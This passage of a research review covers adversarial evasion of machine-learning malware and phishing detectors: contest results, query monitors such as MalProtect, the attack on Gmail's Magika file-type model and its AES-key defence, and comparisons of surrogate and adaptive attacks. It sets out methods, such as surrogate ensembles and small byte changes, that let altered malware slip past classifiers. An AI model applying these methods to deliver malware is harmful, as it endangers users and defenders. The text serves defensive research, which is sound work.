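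Two of the defences were monotonic networks, so adding features could not help the attacker. One of them shared first place with the GRAMS team's defence. The monotonic network was harder to evade but did worse on a measure that combines missed malware with false alarms.

Another defence looked safe in white-box tests. The standard attacks evaded it with about 6% of the malware, roughly the share it missed without any attack. GRAMS, computed without any access to that defence, succeeded with 44%. The standard white-box attacks were evidently too weak to reveal the problem, a danger Athalye and colleagues had warned about.

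### The winning defence of 2020

Microsoft's 2020 contest used real files and pitted five attackers against three defences. A defence had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of benign files and return a result within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs to alter, and the organisers ran the altered files to check that they behaved as before.

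*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning defence, PEberus, and reports that the attackers saw only labels. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attackers saw a probability. This discrepancy affects how the contest compares with the query studies, because seeing a probability is a form of score access.

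PEberus combined signatures, checks for content in parts of a file that the program never uses, a record of files it had already caught, and several classifiers that used different features. It labelled a file malicious if any of these components flagged it. Of the altered files that still worked, 23% evaded PEberus, 58% evaded the runner-up, and 94% evaded a baseline built on EMBER.

The 23% is an average over teams with very different results. One team got all 50 of its files past PEberus, another got 18% of its files through, and a third got none. The first team exploited a general limit of static analysis rather than a weakness specific to the learned models, and Quiring and colleagues suggested adding dynamic analysis.

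The same team made 741 queries, or about 15 per file. It needed so few partly because it had first tried its ideas on local models, and the contest did not count that work. Quiring and colleagues thought that most entrants had relied on general expertise in malware detection rather than systematically attacking a learned model.

### Queries against working days, 2021

The 2021 contest concerned phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained its records from the organisers. Contestants had to alter ten pages, without changing how they looked, until seven detectors each gave them a phishing probability below 0.1. Ties went to the team with the fewest queries. Each page submitted for points counted as seven queries, one per detector, so even a team that succeeded with all ten pages on its first attempt would have used 70 queries.

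Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 608 was one person, who finished on day 12 and so spent at most 12 person-days. The winners were two people who finished on day 42, the last day, and so spent up to 84 person-days. Nobody recorded the hours they worked. The team that used 9,982 queries had probably automated its attack and may have spent the least effort.

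The public ranking also influenced the query counts, because once it showed 608, later teams knew what they had to beat. The winners said they had considered training a surrogate on the detectors' answers but decided it would take too many queries. With a hidden ranking, they might have chosen it. A low query count can therefore reflect the contest's rules and a great deal of thought that the count leaves out. Studies that compare attacks by queries alone also miss these factors.

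### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Contestants try to beat a model because the rules reward it, but a criminal wants to get a file or page past a detector with as little money and effort as possible, and may not care whether the detector uses a model. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that such attackers mostly rely on simple tactics and educated guesses.

They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They could not trace any incident to gradient computations.

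They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector for July 2022. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most popular targets, and had passed 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have altered to confuse the detector. All 100 showed simple changes, mostly to a company's name or logo, and some of these tricks are ones phishers have used for decades.

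Their explanation is economic. In an online exchange they reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that optimising an altered file takes few resources compared with building a tool whose files vary enough that defenders cannot recognise them by a common trace. He also asked why a company should prioritise such attacks when many simpler ones already get through.

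This is reasonable evidence that simple methods are common and often sufficient, but much weaker evidence that gradient attacks do not happen. An incident enters a database only if somebody notices it, works out the cause and reports it, and malware victims seldom learn how the attacker prepared the file. The phishing sample has a similar gap because it contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a page had evaded the detector by a wide margin, the detector would have confidently labeled it benign and no analyst would have seen it.

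It is also hard to tell from an altered page how its maker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. When they presented the paper in 2023, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". For the same reason, one cannot tell from the sample how many of the phishers had adjusted their pages after seeing earlier ones blocked, which would be a crude feedback-driven attack.

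Later papers have repeated the claim without adding much support. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese on the lack of real cases. The 2026 paper also gives a separate reason for doubt in its own field, which is that outsiders normally have neither the parameters of a network intrusion detector nor any way to query it.

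Some researchers reply that the question matters less than it seems. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker who computes no gradients could try random changes and keep the best, which is much the same search done less efficiently. Battista Biggio, who led the 2013 study of PDF detectors, told the Sophos team that automated searches can find blind spots even in complex systems. On this view, a gradient attack lets defenders quickly find weaknesses that attackers may find by guesswork. It is not known how often attackers find them that way.

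### AI-written malware is a separate question

Much of the newer evidence on malware and AI concerns programs that AI helped to write, which is different from attacking a classifier. A criminal can have a language model write malware without trying to fool a detector, and can disguise a program written entirely by hand.

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 of them (3%) turned up on customers' computers. Seven of these were versions of one ransomware program, and a single fake recipe application had reached more than 50 organisations. Most of the other 393 samples were demonstrations, files that companies used to test their own security, or conventional malware that borrowed the name of an AI product.

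Palo Alto's software raised an alert for all 12. Unit 42 concludes that AI changed how people wrote the code but not how it behaved, so existing methods could still catch it. Unit 42 describes no case in which an attacker computed gradients or tuned a file against a classifier. Its director of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, said in a 2026 Unit 42 interview that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences.

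The 3% does not measure the rate of AI use among criminals. The data from customers' computers covers December 2024 to June 2025, so it was more than a year old on publication. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of the 405 files by their hashes, which are fingerprints that change if a single byte changes. Evasion attacks produce new versions of files, and a hash search cannot find a version that nobody has collected.

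When the security company Arctic Wolf collected samples of AI-assisted malware, signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of them. This result is weak evidence about learned classifiers, because newly written code often matches no existing signature, whoever wrote it. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the malware to known targeted attacks.

### How deployment changes access

Contest detectors return results promptly and allow repeated attempts. Deployed systems often provide much less information, which affects static gradient attacks and feedback-driven attacks differently.

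| Feature of the deployed system | Static gradient attack | Feedback-driven attack |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers of defence | The surrogate may represent only one of them | A refusal does not show which layer caused it |
| Hidden scores or late answers | No effect on the computation | Each query helps less or takes longer |
| Rate limits | No effect, unless the surrogate needs the target's labels | Fewer or slower queries |
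| Model updates | A finished file may stop working | Earlier answers may mislead, but new queries can correct them |
| Stored submissions | The defender gets the final file | The defender gets the whole series |

Facebook's spam defences, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe with the help of a co-author at the company, use several stages instead of a single model. They check in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. The neural networks that research papers usually attack are mainly in the last stage. Rapid repeated queries can trigger the first check before any of those networks processes the content. A blocked user cannot tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

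Malware detection products, like spam filters, combine several methods. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that AI security researchers often study models in isolation, while companies use them as parts of larger systems. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that only 20% included experiments on a real system.

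Layers of detection help less when they share weaknesses. Suppose an altered file has an even chance of passing each of three checks. It passes all three one time in eight if the checks fail independently, but half the time if a file that fools one check always fools the others. Layers can also add false alarms. Three checks that each wrongly flag 0.1% of benign files may together flag up to 0.3%. PEberus used classifiers with different features to make shared failures less likely, but they all relied on static analysis, which let one team evade them all.

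An attacker can have even less than label-only access. With the commercial phishing detector, an attacker could learn the verdict only by subscribing to the product and waiting to see whether the page appeared on its blocklist. Dang and colleagues' search needed hundreds of labels for one PDF, which would be very slow to collect this way. Rate limits on an online service also slow such a search. They do not restrict someone who runs an antivirus product on their own machine, as Song and colleagues did, unless the product depends on the vendor's servers for its verdict.

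Submissions also give the defender material to study. Analysts reviewed the pages that the phishing detector could not classify confidently, and the company used their decisions to improve it. Berlin predicted that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool. He was describing his own company's product and gave no measurements. If he is right, even an attack that begins offline will work for only a limited time once its files circulate.

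A moving target defence switches between several models, or replaces them after a set number of queries, to make earlier answers less useful to an attacker. Rashid and Such tested several of these defences on Android and Windows features in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in some cases, and the attacker could sometimes work out from the answers how a system switched models. Surrogates trained on the target's labels for 100 or fewer files were enough for a high success rate. That is far fewer than the thousands of queries some earlier surrogate attacks used, so a rate limit has to be strict to prevent such attacks.

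### Watching the sequence of queries

Dang and colleagues suggested storing past queries and looking for runs of similar ones, an approach called a stateful defence. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applied it to image classifiers, cancelling accounts whose queries were too similar. The attacks it tested would have needed at least 200 accounts to produce one image that fooled the classifier.

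Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, designed a stateful defence specifically for malware classifiers. They call it the first of its kind, although PEberus had already included a simple record of caught files. MalProtect examines each query before the classifier does. It keeps the latest 10,000 queries from all users together, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading them over several accounts. It then computes six scores from four kinds of evidence:

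- how few features separate the query from the most similar earlier one;
- how many features it has in common with an earlier query;
- how many features it has in total, compared with the training data and with recent queries;
- how unfamiliar its combination of features is, again compared with both.

For the last of these, MalProtect uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs and makes larger errors on unusual ones. The similarity score has a simple formula:

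S₁ = (d_avg − d_min)/d_avg

Here d_min is the number of features that differ between the new query and the most similar earlier query, and d_avg is the average difference between files in the training data. If files normally differ in 40 features and the new query differs from an earlier one in only 4, the score is (40 − 4)/40 = 0.9. A query that isn't close to any earlier one scores near zero.

A small model, trained on more than 1,000 examples of normal use and attacks, combines the six scores into a decision. If the model detects an attack, MalProtect returns the label "malicious" without querying the classifier. The attacker sees what looks like an ordinary failure and does not learn that the query triggered the monitor.

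Rashid and Such tested it in front of six classifiers that already had other defences. The table shows the results for an attacker who got only labels from the target but knew the training data and the features. The success rates are averages over the six classifiers.

| Collection | Highest success without MalProtect | Success with MalProtect | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 13% | About 6 |
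| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 5% | About 6 |
| DREBIN (Android) | 91% | 6% | About 2 |

Three stateful defences adapted from other fields did worse, with attackers' average success rates ranging from 19% to 71%. The defence with the 19% rate also raised many false alarms. Rashid and Such say that similarity alone is a poor guide for malware because an attacker can add many features at once, making two versions of a program look quite different.

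They also tested an attacker who knew how MalProtect worked and tried to make each query look normal. This hardly improved the success rate, but they used only one such strategy, on the two Android collections and one classifier. All the attacks altered lists of features, under rules meant to preserve what the program does, and produced no working files.

The evidence on false alarms is less convincing. Rashid and Such report a false-alarm rate close to that of the classifier alone and overall accuracy above 90%. But altered malware made up 10% to 90% of the queries in their test, and they left out the case with no altered malware. Almost every query in ordinary use is innocent, so the test does not establish that MalProtect would stay within the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Nguyen and colleagues consider tolerable.

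A longer record of queries also makes each verdict slower. With 10,000 stored queries, a verdict took up to about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the size of the record. A service that receives a million files a day would get 10,000 queries in about 14 minutes, and searching a full day's record would take at least 40 seconds at the same speed. A graphics processor cut the time by roughly half in some tests, and further optimisation could help, but a defender still has to choose how many past queries to keep.

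### What a query monitor misses

In a static gradient attack, the target receives only the finished file, so a monitor cannot look for a series of near-identical versions. If the attacker first queried the target to train a surrogate, those queries may have been ordinary, unrelated files. A rate limit might restrict them, but a search for near-identical versions would find little.

MalProtect is a partial exception because the most influential of its six scores requires no record of earlier queries. That score measures how much a query differs from the training data, so it can flag a strange file on its first appearance. Rashid and Such report some protection against transferred attacks. Because the score doesn't depend on query history, their results do not show how much of MalProtect's success came from monitoring sequences of queries.

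Even against feedback-driven attacks, a monitor needs a threshold for how similar queries must be to count as suspicious. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of monitors can detect at a given false-alarm rate. A looser definition of similarity catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users whose queries happen to be alike.

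*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that monitors that compare queries in pairs are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to the similarity limit. In June 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* still listed innocent queries that resemble each other as an unsolved problem, giving the example of successive images from a security camera. Malware scanners probably face the same problem with successive releases of one program. Quiring and colleagues had allowed for this in 2020 by having PEberus store only files it had labelled malicious, because storing benign ones might have pushed its false alarms over the contest's 1% limit.

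## An open model inside Gmail's malware scanning, 2025

A query monitor doesn't help when attackers can test changes on their own copy of the target. Google made such a copy available when it published a model that also helped scan Gmail attachments. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported what an attacker could do with the published model and how Google changed the version in Gmail.

### A model that sorts files

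The model, Magika, identifies a file's type, such as PDF, Windows program or JavaScript code, from its contents. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Magika* as a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. They trained it on 24 million files of 113 types. On about 1.2 million other files, it averaged 99% on the F1 score, which penalizes both missed files and wrong identifications.

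In Gmail, after a fast signature check, Magika and some older tools decide which specialised scanner should examine an attachment. Magika does not judge whether the file is malicious; the chosen scanner looks for malware in its own type of file. Running every scanner on every file would take too many resources, because Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week. According to Google's *Magika* (2024), the announcement of the public release, better sorting let the company send 11% more files to its specialised document scanners. But if Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

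Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers might use the public model to find small changes to a file that cause it to misidentify the file's type, and that making the model resistant would take significant work. Gmail adopted Magika anyway, alongside its older tools, because it identified many important file types more accurately.

### White-box access to a deployed system

Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran exactly the Magika model that Google had published. They sent several files through Gmail and saw behaviour that matched the public version. Anyone who had downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to part of a working security system. The researchers built a static gradient attack and queried Gmail only to confirm that they had the right model.

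The team first tested Magika on altered files that did not have to remain valid. They took 1,130 files, ten of each type, and counted how many bytes the attack had to change before Magika misidentified the type. Fewer than three bytes were enough for over half of the files, and five were enough for 90%. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and allowed only changes that kept the file valid. The attack succeeded in 90% of cases with 13 changed bytes, and it always succeeded with more. Office documents needed the most changes.

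Thirteen bytes make up nearly 1% of what Magika reads, though they are a tiny part of a file of several megabytes. Kolosnjaji and colleagues had changed a similar share of the bytes their network read, and at most 60% of their files evaded it. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues count bytes mainly to compare defences. They point out that malware is still malware after 1,000 changes if it still works, and that nobody judges it by eye as they would an altered photograph.

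The 90% is the share of files whose type Magika got wrong. It doesn't measure what share of malicious files Gmail delivered. Most of the test files were probably harmless, because they came from Magika's own test set, and Fratantonio and colleagues had left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus product flagged. The result for valid files is also based on only about 70 files, if each of the seven formats contributed its ten.

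### One file through Gmail

The team wanted to know whether a wrong file type could defeat the whole system. With Gmail's permission, they sent an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it.

The demonstration was done under narrow conditions. Nasr and colleagues chose a PDF that popular antivirus products already missed, so the signature check was unlikely to stop it. The file also had to pass Gmail's other checks on file type, and the steps needed to do this might prevent some recipients' computers from opening it normally. The team confirmed that the malicious behaviour survived in the files they used, but did not confirm this for all formats.

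A single delivery is not enough to estimate a success rate. The paper also does not report what Gmail did with the same PDF when only the change aimed at Magika was removed, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to Magika's mistake.

### What the parameters are worth

The simplest response to the attack is to retrain the model and keep the new parameters private. Training depends on random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the files, so a second run produces different parameters even with the same design and similar data. In the team's tests, ten-byte changes computed on one such model succeeded against another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when computed with the target's own parameters.

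In most earlier comparisons, the surrogate also differed from the target in its training data or model type. Here the two differed in little more than the random seed, and the attack's success rate still fell by well over half.

An attacker can recover most of that loss by training several surrogates and looking for one change that fools all of them, since such a change is less likely to depend on a quirk of one training run. Adding even one surrogate helped noticeably, and with many, the attack succeeded almost as often as a direct attack on the target.

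This approach requires computing time instead of queries. Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days to train Magika on a machine with one graphics card. At that speed, training 512 surrogates would take more than nine years on one such machine, or a week on 512 of them. An attacker could save time by stopping early, since Magika was already very accurate after a few passes through its training data. Even so, training that many surrogates is more practical for a well-funded attacker than for a casual one.

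### Defences that more surrogates could overcome

Giving the private model a different architecture made attacks harder to transfer than retraining alone did. The attacker could respond by using surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers, which again improved the attack but did not guarantee success.

The team next kept secret which parts of a file the private model reads. They moved the three segments and varied their lengths, but kept the total at 1,536 bytes. This sharply reduced how often attacks transferred from a single surrogate and generally preserved accuracy on ordinary files. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates, each with a different guess about the segments, could still raise the success rate above 90%. A hybrid attack needed fewer surrogates because it first queried the target to narrow down the guesses, then trained surrogates only on the most likely ones.

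Adversarial training gave the private model limited protection. The team trained three versions on files altered to fool the public model, with at most 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. Attackers who changed more bytes than a version's training covered succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte version and to below 90% with the 15-byte version. If Gmail's mix of files resembled the test set's, a loss of two percentage points would mean two billion more misidentified files in every 100 billion. An attacker could also train surrogates in the same way, so the team did not pursue this defence.

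A similar idea had given better results on images. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to resist attacks computed on a few public models. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their classifier was right 62% of the time under the strongest such attack, compared with 36% for the best classifier given ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about two percentage points. But they assumed that the attacker had to use public models unchanged, whereas the attacker in the Gmail study trained new ones.

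The last of these defences changes the public model instead of the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied companies that run a large image classifier on their servers and publish a smaller version for phones. With the small version, an attacker needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the large one. Their remedy, called similarity unpairing, trains the public model to minimise

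L = L_class + λC

Here L_class is the usual classification loss, C measures how similar the public model's gradients are to the private model's, and λ sets the weight on similarity. Nasr and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between the gradients for C. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a change to the public model's parameters lowers the cosine from 0.9 to 0.1. The second term falls by 0.4, so the change reduces the total loss if it raises the classification loss by less than 0.4.

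In tests by Hong and colleagues, attacks computed on the unpaired models transferred 50% to 80% less often. With Magika, unpairing reduced transfer from the public model and barely affected its accuracy. But an attacker who knew about the defence could train more surrogates with the same formula, which considerably reduced the number of bytes needed for 90% success.

### A secret key in front of the network

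The defence Google put into Gmail follows Kerckhoffs' principle in that its method is public and only a short key is secret. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) had already proposed this for classifiers in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*.

Nasr and colleagues used part of AES, a standard encryption method. Before the network reads the 1,536 bytes, a preprocessing step divides them into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with the key. The same key always scrambles identical blocks the same way, so the network can still learn what each file type looks like when scrambled. A surrogate trained with a different key learns different patterns, and if a change to a file fools the surrogate, the target's key scrambles that change differently.

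AES works in rounds, and each round spreads a small change in the input more widely. With full AES, changing a single bit of the file would drastically change the network's input, which would make file types very hard to learn. The team found that extra rounds reduced accuracy significantly, as did a version of AES that links each block to the one before. They settled on a single round applied to each block separately, which they reported had little effect on accuracy. This step took less than a microsecond per file, while Magika takes several thousand times as long.

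In the main test, the attacker had Magika's public design and training code, similar data, and 512 surrogates with different keys and random seeds. Changes computed to fool all the surrogates at once fooled the protected model only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. Some of those successes may not be due to the surrogates, because changing many bytes at random also caused errors.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say that a defender should be able to replace a secret used in a defense easily, and that an attacker should not be able to extract it with queries. The hidden choice of segments fails the second condition, since the attacker could narrow it down from the target's answers. Replacing the AES key requires training a new network, because the old one learned from files scrambled with the old key, but Fratantonio and colleagues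 say that retraining takes days and can run automatically. There is less evidence on whether the key meets the second condition, because the Gmail study reports no attempt to learn it through queries.

The defence offers little protection if someone leaks both the private parameters and the key, because the attacker then has white-box access again. It also does not rule out a feedback-driven attack that needs neither, such as emailing test files, as Dang and colleagues had imagined. Nasr and colleagues accept that a search with enough queries could still succeed, but Google can limit and monitor such queries.

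### Open release or secrecy

*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) uses security cameras to illustrate the risk of sharing a model across devices. An attacker cannot experiment on a camera in a bank vault, but may be able to buy a cheap home camera that runs the same network. Downloading Magika gave an attacker the same opportunity against Gmail. The problem arose because Google used identical parameters in Gmail and the public model, and the company could fix that without withdrawing the public model.

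Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that releasing Magika made the attack easier, but they argue that it also let researchers study a real system and develop a better defence. Their study is imperfect evidence of that benefit, because all ten of them worked on it for Google or Google DeepMind and several had helped to build Magika, so they could have tested a private model too. The release did let outsiders look for the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues mention no criminal who had used it, but that does not show that nobody had.

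Keeping the model secret would have given only partial protection. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, a 2025 paper, accepts that hiding how a system works can protect it but warns against making this the main protection. The results with other random seeds support the warning, because an attacker without the private parameters could still do well with enough surrogates. But those attackers had Magika's published design and training code, and no experiment tested an attacker limited to what would have been available if Google had released nothing.

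That missing case matters for judging the release. Hong and colleagues define the harm from publishing a model as

P(attack succeeds with the public model) − P(attack succeeds without it)

For the protected Gmail model, the first probability was 20% at 50 changed bytes, so the harm for this kind of attack can be at most 20 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues go further and conclude that the public version gives an attacker no advantage against a private model with such a defence. That may be right, but they would need the second probability to show it.

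A company could eliminate the difference by building its public model with separate data and a separate design, since an attacker could build such a model without help. Hong and colleagues reject this as impractical because the company would have to maintain two training systems, and the small public model would probably be less accurate than one derived from the private model.

Google kept Magika open. In November 2025, a month after the study appeared, it released Magika 1.0, which recognises more than 200 file types, and reported over a million downloads a month (*Announcing Magika 1.0*, 2025). Nasr and colleagues published the code for their defence, but withheld the attack code and could not share Google's training data. Outsiders can therefore examine how the defence works, but cannot fully repeat the tests behind the 20% figure.

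## Stored examples and adaptive attacks compared on the same targets

Demontis and colleagues, and later Nasr and colleagues in their study of Gmail's file sorting, measured how often inputs prepared on one model fooled another. Most of the query studies measured how well an attacker could do with repeated attempts. The detectors, files and permitted changes differed too much for a fair comparison of the success rates. In August 2026, McFadden and colleagues published a comparison that keeps all three the same. One attacker submits a stored example, which is a version of the file prepared on a surrogate and left unchanged. The other keeps altering the file until the target accepts it or the queries run out.

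### Two uses of one surrogate

The targets were seven kinds of Android detector, including the original DREBIN classifier, its hardened version Sec-SVM and several neural networks. Each kind had three versions, which used 379, 10,000 or 11,912 features to describe an app. The team trained every version once on apps from 2021 and once on apps from 2022. This gave 42 surrogate models (7 × 3 × 2) and 42 target models, or 1,764 pairs. The team repeated everything with ten random seeds.

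The 224,965 apps came from Google Play, and about a tenth were malicious. The team split each training year's apps in half, trained the surrogates on one half and the targets on the other, and attacked each target with malware from the year after its training. For the attacks, they used only malicious apps that all the detectors had caught.

The target returned only labels, and the attacker could request at most 20 per app. Before contacting the target, the attacker used the surrogate to train a policy for altering apps and submitting them. The team used this policy for both attacks. For a stored example, the policy altered an app until the surrogate accepted it, and the target classified that version once. In the adaptive attack, the policy submitted versions directly to the target and continued after each rejection.

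| How surrogate and target differed | Stored examples | Adaptive attack | Average queries per app, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the individual training apps (matched) | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Training year | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Kind of classifier | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Features | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| Classifier, features and year | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| All 1,764 pairs | 43.3% | 78.8% | 7.4 |

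The adaptive attack led by 32 to 43 percentage points in every row. A different training year affected neither attack. Stored examples lost about 15 points when the surrogate was a different kind of classifier, and only a little more when everything differed. The adaptive attack declined more gradually and needed more queries as it did.

The adaptive attack lost more effectiveness when the surrogate and target used different features than when they used different classifiers. With shared features, each change still affects the target's input as it did the surrogate's, so extra queries can make up for a decision boundary in an unexpected place. Extra queries cannot help when a change has no effect on the target's features, which can happen when the two feature sets differ. A surrogate with only 379 features was especially limiting because its policy had learned to influence only a small part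 of the input to a target with more features.

The hardest target was a detector trained with reinforcement learning. When the classifier, features and year all differed, stored examples fooled it 4.2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 41.1% of the time.

### How much of the gain comes from adapting

The stored examples came from the learned policy, not from gradients. Because both attacks used the same policy, the test isolates the effect of continuing the attack against the target. However, the 43.3% success rate does not apply to static gradient attacks. The closest figure for true gradient examples comes from Alevcan and colleagues, who got about half of their malware past a random forest, but their features and false alarm rate were too different to compare.

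The stored examples were also weaker than they could have been, because each attempt stopped as soon as the surrogate accepted the app, only just past its decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues had avoided this by using high-confidence examples. An attacker who pushed the examples further might therefore have done better than 43.3% without ever querying the target.

A larger problem is that the stored examples had a single try and the adaptive attack had up to 20. McFadden and colleagues also tested an attack that chose at random from the same set of changes. It succeeded for 59.4% of apps across all pairs, 16 points more than the stored examples, without learning anything from a surrogate. Even with matched models, random choice reached 62.6% and stored examples 59.4%. As a rough estimate, repeated tries account for 16 points of the adaptive attack's 35-point lead, and the policy's training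 for the other 19.

The target's answers also influence the attack less than the word "adaptive" suggests. The policy chooses each change based on the app's current features, so a rejection makes it continue but does not affect which change it makes next. Giving the other attacker 20 stored versions of each app would be a fairer test of adaptation, but the study does not include this test.

The adaptive attack needed at most three queries on average to overtake the stored examples. Against a different kind of classifier with the same features, it needed about two. Stored examples therefore have the advantage only when the attacker gets just one or two answers per file.

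Two older attacks in the same test show how much success depends on the source of the guidance. The attack by He and colleagues was designed to use the target's scores. When it got only labels from the target and had to rely on a surrogate's scores, it succeeded for 61.5% of apps, hardly more than random choice, although it also had fewer changes to choose from.

The other was the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks the changes that most reduce the surrogate's score. On a linear detector, this amounts to following the gradient. With matched models and up to 20 queries, it equalled the learned policy on both linear detectors, at about 99%. Against the detector trained by reinforcement, it reached only 25.2%, compared with 90.2% for the policy. A surrogate's gradient can therefore work as well as a trained policy, at least when the surrogate and target are both linear and very similar.

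The absolute success rates call for some caution. Before any attack, the detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of the next year's malware on average, and the test covers only apps that every detector still caught. The team also calculated how each change would affect an app's features and did not build every altered app, so the results leave out construction failures like those Pierazzi and colleagues encountered.

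The adaptive attack's advantage over random choice also depended on the definition of malware. In the main results, which count an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products flag it, the advantage was 19 percentage points. With a threshold of four products, the adaptive attack succeeded for 94.1% of apps and random choice for 81.8%, which reduced the advantage to 12 points.

### The cost of a thousand files

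Suppose each attacker starts with 1,000 malicious apps and gets the average results above:

| | Stored examples | Adaptive attack | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the target | 1,000 | 7,400 | 10,400 |
| Apps that evade it | 433 | 788 | 594 |
| Submissions per evading app | 2.3 | 9.4 | 17.5 |

The adaptive attack gets 355 more apps past the target than the stored examples do, and uses 6,400 more queries, or about 18 for each additional app. That number is 7 with matched models and about 24 when the classifier, features and year all differ.

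Many of these queries went to apps that never evaded the target. If all 212 of those apps used their full 20 queries, they account for 4,240 of the 7,400, and the 788 successes averaged about four queries each. A lower cap would save many of the queries used on failures but lose some of the successes, so the figure of 9.4 queries per success depends partly on the cap of 20.

These figures leave out work done before the attack, as query counts often do. That work required no queries to the target, because the surrogates learned from separately labelled apps. It did require a large labelled collection and enough computing time to train the surrogate and policy. Preparation need not take long. Alevcan and colleagues ran their whole process in under 15 minutes on ordinary hardware, although their surrogate needed the target's labels.

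A defender would see a thousand unrelated submissions from the stored examples, but a series of related versions of most apps from the adaptive attack. Rashid and Such's monitor detected label-only attacks after about two to six queries, so it might interrupt some of these series. Nobody has reported testing it against this adaptive attack, which makes fewer queries than most of the attacks the monitor was designed to catch.

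### Gradient examples against detectors that watch behaviour

*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) tested static gradient attacks at two levels of attacker access, against dynamic detectors that read sequences of API calls, like those Rosenberg and colleagues had attacked. The white-box attacker had the target's parameters. The black-box attacker could neither see the parameters nor query the target, and instead computed the changes on another detector with a different design and training data. The study therefore measures how much less effective the attack is when the attacker doesn't know the target, but not how much of that loss feedback could recover.

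In feature space, the white-box attack made more than 97% of the malicious sequences evade the detector. The team then built the altered programs and ran each one five times. Programs often behave differently from one run to the next, for example because the network responds differently, so a change computed for one recorded sequence may not work on another. This variation is a particular problem for attacks computed in advance, but it does not arise with detectors that only read the file.

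In these tests, between 57% and 99% of runs evaded the white-box target, depending on the version of the attack and the limits on its changes. The 99% comes from only 73 runs under tight limits. With the loosest limits, the two versions of the attack succeeded in 57% and 65% of runs. Tests confirmed that about 89% of the altered programs kept their original behaviour. The team considers this a lower bound because some of the differences in behaviour may have been chance variation between runs.

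Success ranged from 47% to 63% against the unfamiliar detector. Having to build real programs thus seems to have reduced the attacker's success at least as much as not knowing the target did. The comparison is rough because the two detectors differed and some of the black-box results come from fewer than 100 runs.

The black-box target was also a poor detector for this malware. At its designers' recommended threshold, intended to give a 0.1% false alarm rate, it could not reliably recognise the original files. Digregorio and colleagues therefore chose thresholds at which it wrongly flagged 10% to 32.5% of benign programs. No operator could use such a detector, so the results are weak evidence about a working product. The team left testing adversarial training for later work.

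### Gradients and scores against one Windows detector

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, April 2026) tested a gradient attack and a feedback-driven attack on the same detector. The detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. It is drift-adaptive, meaning it retrains regularly to keep up with changes in malware. The tests covered five monthly updates from 2024, at false alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

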